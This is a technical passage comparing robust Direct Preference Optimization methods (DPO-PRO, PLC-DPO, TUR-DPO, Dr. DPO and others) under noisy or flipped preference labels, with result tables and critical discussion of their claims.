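An adversary that can reweight whole examples may concentrate on unusual prompts or answers. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, restrict it to the probability that one answer beats the other. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of that probability and moves it against the policy's current view by

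√(ρ q(1 − q)),

stopping at 0 or 1, where ρ sets the size of the hedge. This takes almost no extra computation. For q = 0.74 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary lowers the probability to 0.60 and the best margin falls to 0.41. If q is between about 0.35 and 0.65, the best margin is zero, so DPO-PRO treats close calls as ties.

The following table shows the reward gap that each loss fits when 74% of a pair's many labels favour A.

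| Loss | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.59 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 2.20 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 2.09 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Infinite |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.52 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.41 |

The correct gap is 2.20 if 20% of the labels were flipped and 1.05 if none were. The labels on this pair look the same in both cases, so no loss can determine the correct gap from them. The user has to choose one by setting ε, β′, τ or ρ.

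DPO-PRO also needs q to be strictly between 0 and 1. Such a probability could come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to a language model or a reward model's scores. With one yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the hedge is zero and DPO-PRO becomes DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first.

They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback with probabilities from a reward model, mixing in the reversed preference at a rate of 30% or 60%. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, according to the reward model and GPT-4o-mini.

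| Loss | Reward model, 0% | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o-mini, 0% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but at 30% noise Dr. DPO did best according to both judges, and DPO also beat DPO-PRO. We would expect this from the fitted gaps, because flipping 30% of the labels shrinks them, Dr. DPO enlarges them again and DPO-PRO shrinks them further. At 60%, most of the preference labels are wrong, so a method that learns less from them does less harm. DPO-PRO does have an advantage there, but few people would knowingly train on such data.

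In a second task, models wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls. As label noise rose from 0% to 30%, DPO's win rate fell from 55.0% to 45.0%, but Dr. DPO's rose from 40.0% to 54.8% and DPO-PRO's from 35.3% to 63.9%. Worse labels are unlikely to have caused such large improvements, and the same is true of Dr. DPO's improvement on the HH dialogues.

### Reversing suspect labels

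Dr. DPO can only ignore a pair with a flipped label, even though the pair would be informative if one knew about the flip. PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, is designed to use that information. For every pair, it calculates weights for three possibilities: the label is right, the label is flipped, or the answers are too close to call. It uses these weights to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the answers swapped, and a loss that shrinks the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO, and the correction is stronger when one possibility has much more weight than the others.

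The weights come from the policy's own margin, after subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A pair with a margin far above the average is treated as correctly labelled, and one far below as flipped. A pair's weight can therefore shift towards a flip even when its margin is positive, meaning the policy agrees with its label. For example, if the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 is 1.5 standard deviations below average.

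PLC-DPO seems to overestimate how many labels are wrong. When Cho and colleagues corrupted 5% of the pairs, it gave 26.5% of its total weight to the flip case, and at 30% corruption it gave 47%. Some of the excess may come from labels that were already wrong before the corruption, and the confidence rule reduces the effect of this excess.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with Dr. DPO, ROPO (the loss and filter of Liang and colleagues) and *RE-PO*, which reweights each pair's recorded preference and its reverse by their estimated reliability. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured win rates against DPO trained on the original labels.

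| Method | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

PLC-DPO lost 5 points as flipped labels rose from 0% to 30%, while Dr. DPO lost 19. The benchmark has 80 questions, so each figure has a standard error of around 5 points, which may explain the peaks at 20%. PLC-DPO was also far ahead of DPO before any labels were flipped, so the table partly measures a benefit other than tolerance of wrong labels. That benefit isn't universal, since the same model scored below DPO on two of the seven benchmarks with the original labels.

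Reversal appears to matter, since PLC-DPO's average win rate over four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the flip case. Without the initial period of plain DPO and the confidence rule, it fell to 48.9%. Removing the tie case lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points, but that case was useful when the data contained many ties. After Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally scored answers, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

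### Using evidence from outside the policy

TUR-DPO, by Abas and colleagues, judges each pair by the reasoning in its answers. A model breaks each answer into claims and links them in a graph, and a verifier estimates whether each claim is correct. Repeating the extraction shows how stable the graph is. The loss is

−w log σ(m + γΔr),

where Δr is the difference in a score for correctness and sound structure, and γ sets its strength. The weight w is 1.2/(1 + u), kept between 0.05 and 1, where u is the average uncertainty of the two answers. At u = 0.74, w is 0.69, the median on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

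When Abas and colleagues flipped 30% of the GSM8K labels at random, TUR-DPO's score fell from 62.8 to 51.3, a drop of 11.5 points, against 16.6 for DPO. At 20% flips it scored 55.9, 8.3 points above DPO. TUR-DPO held up better than DPO at every rate. If these scores are accuracies, though, at 30% it too ended slightly below the model before preference training.

The formula doesn't explain this resistance. Swapping two answers leaves their average uncertainty unchanged, so a random flip doesn't lower w. The added reward seems to make wrong labels more harmful, because it gives flipped pairs more weight at the start of training. If γΔr is 1 for a correctly labelled pair, its gradient weight starts at σ(−1), or 0.27. If the label is flipped, γΔr is −1 and the weight starts at 0.73. In DPO both start at 0.5. Yet turning the reward off lowered accuracy on the original labels from 62.8% to 58.9%,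 so the reward appears to help somehow.

TUR-DPO needs a graph extractor and a verifier that work in the relevant subject, and Abas and colleagues report that it adds about 15% more computation. Down-weighting uncertain pairs makes more sense for labels that are wrong because the question was difficult than for labels flipped at random.

### When hard but correct pairs lose their influence

A method that uses the policy's margin to identify flipped labels can treat correct labels as flipped and make reward errors worse. Suppose the longer answer is better in 90% of pairs and the shorter one in the other 10%. All margins start at zero, so Dr. DPO weights every pair equally and the policy first learns to prefer longer answers. The margins of the 10% then turn negative. By the time they reach −4, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 has reduced those pairs' influence on the gradient to 7% of its initial strength,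 while DPO has nearly doubled it. Those pairs were the only evidence against a bias towards length. PLC-DPO may go further and train on their reversed labels.

Abas and colleagues warn of this feedback when weights depend on the model being trained, because pairs the model already favours gain weight and make it more confident. They suggest calculating the weights with a frozen or delayed copy of the model. Their own weights avoid the loop if the verifier is independent, but can be too low for difficult problems, whose reasoning graphs tend to be fragile even when the label is right. cDPO and rDPO apply the same rule to every pair, hard or easy, though cDPO's finite target can stop training too early on a pair that needs a large change.

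Reweighting can't detect a mistake that most of the labels share. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse models that label their own answers by majority vote. If a model gets a two-option question right 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong label more likely to win, and only outside information can reveal the error. Their version of Dr. DPO sets β′ separately for each prompt, reweighting more strongly where the votes are split. They claim it reduces only the errors that come from taking too few samples.

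Cho and colleagues made one outside check, using an independent reward model. On pairs they hadn't corrupted, a label the reward model disputed had a higher flip weight than an undisputed one 78% of the time. But a reward model can share the policy's biases. Having people re-examine a sample of the pairs the policy contradicts most would show more directly whether those pairs are mislabelled and should get less weight, or are merely hard and should get more.
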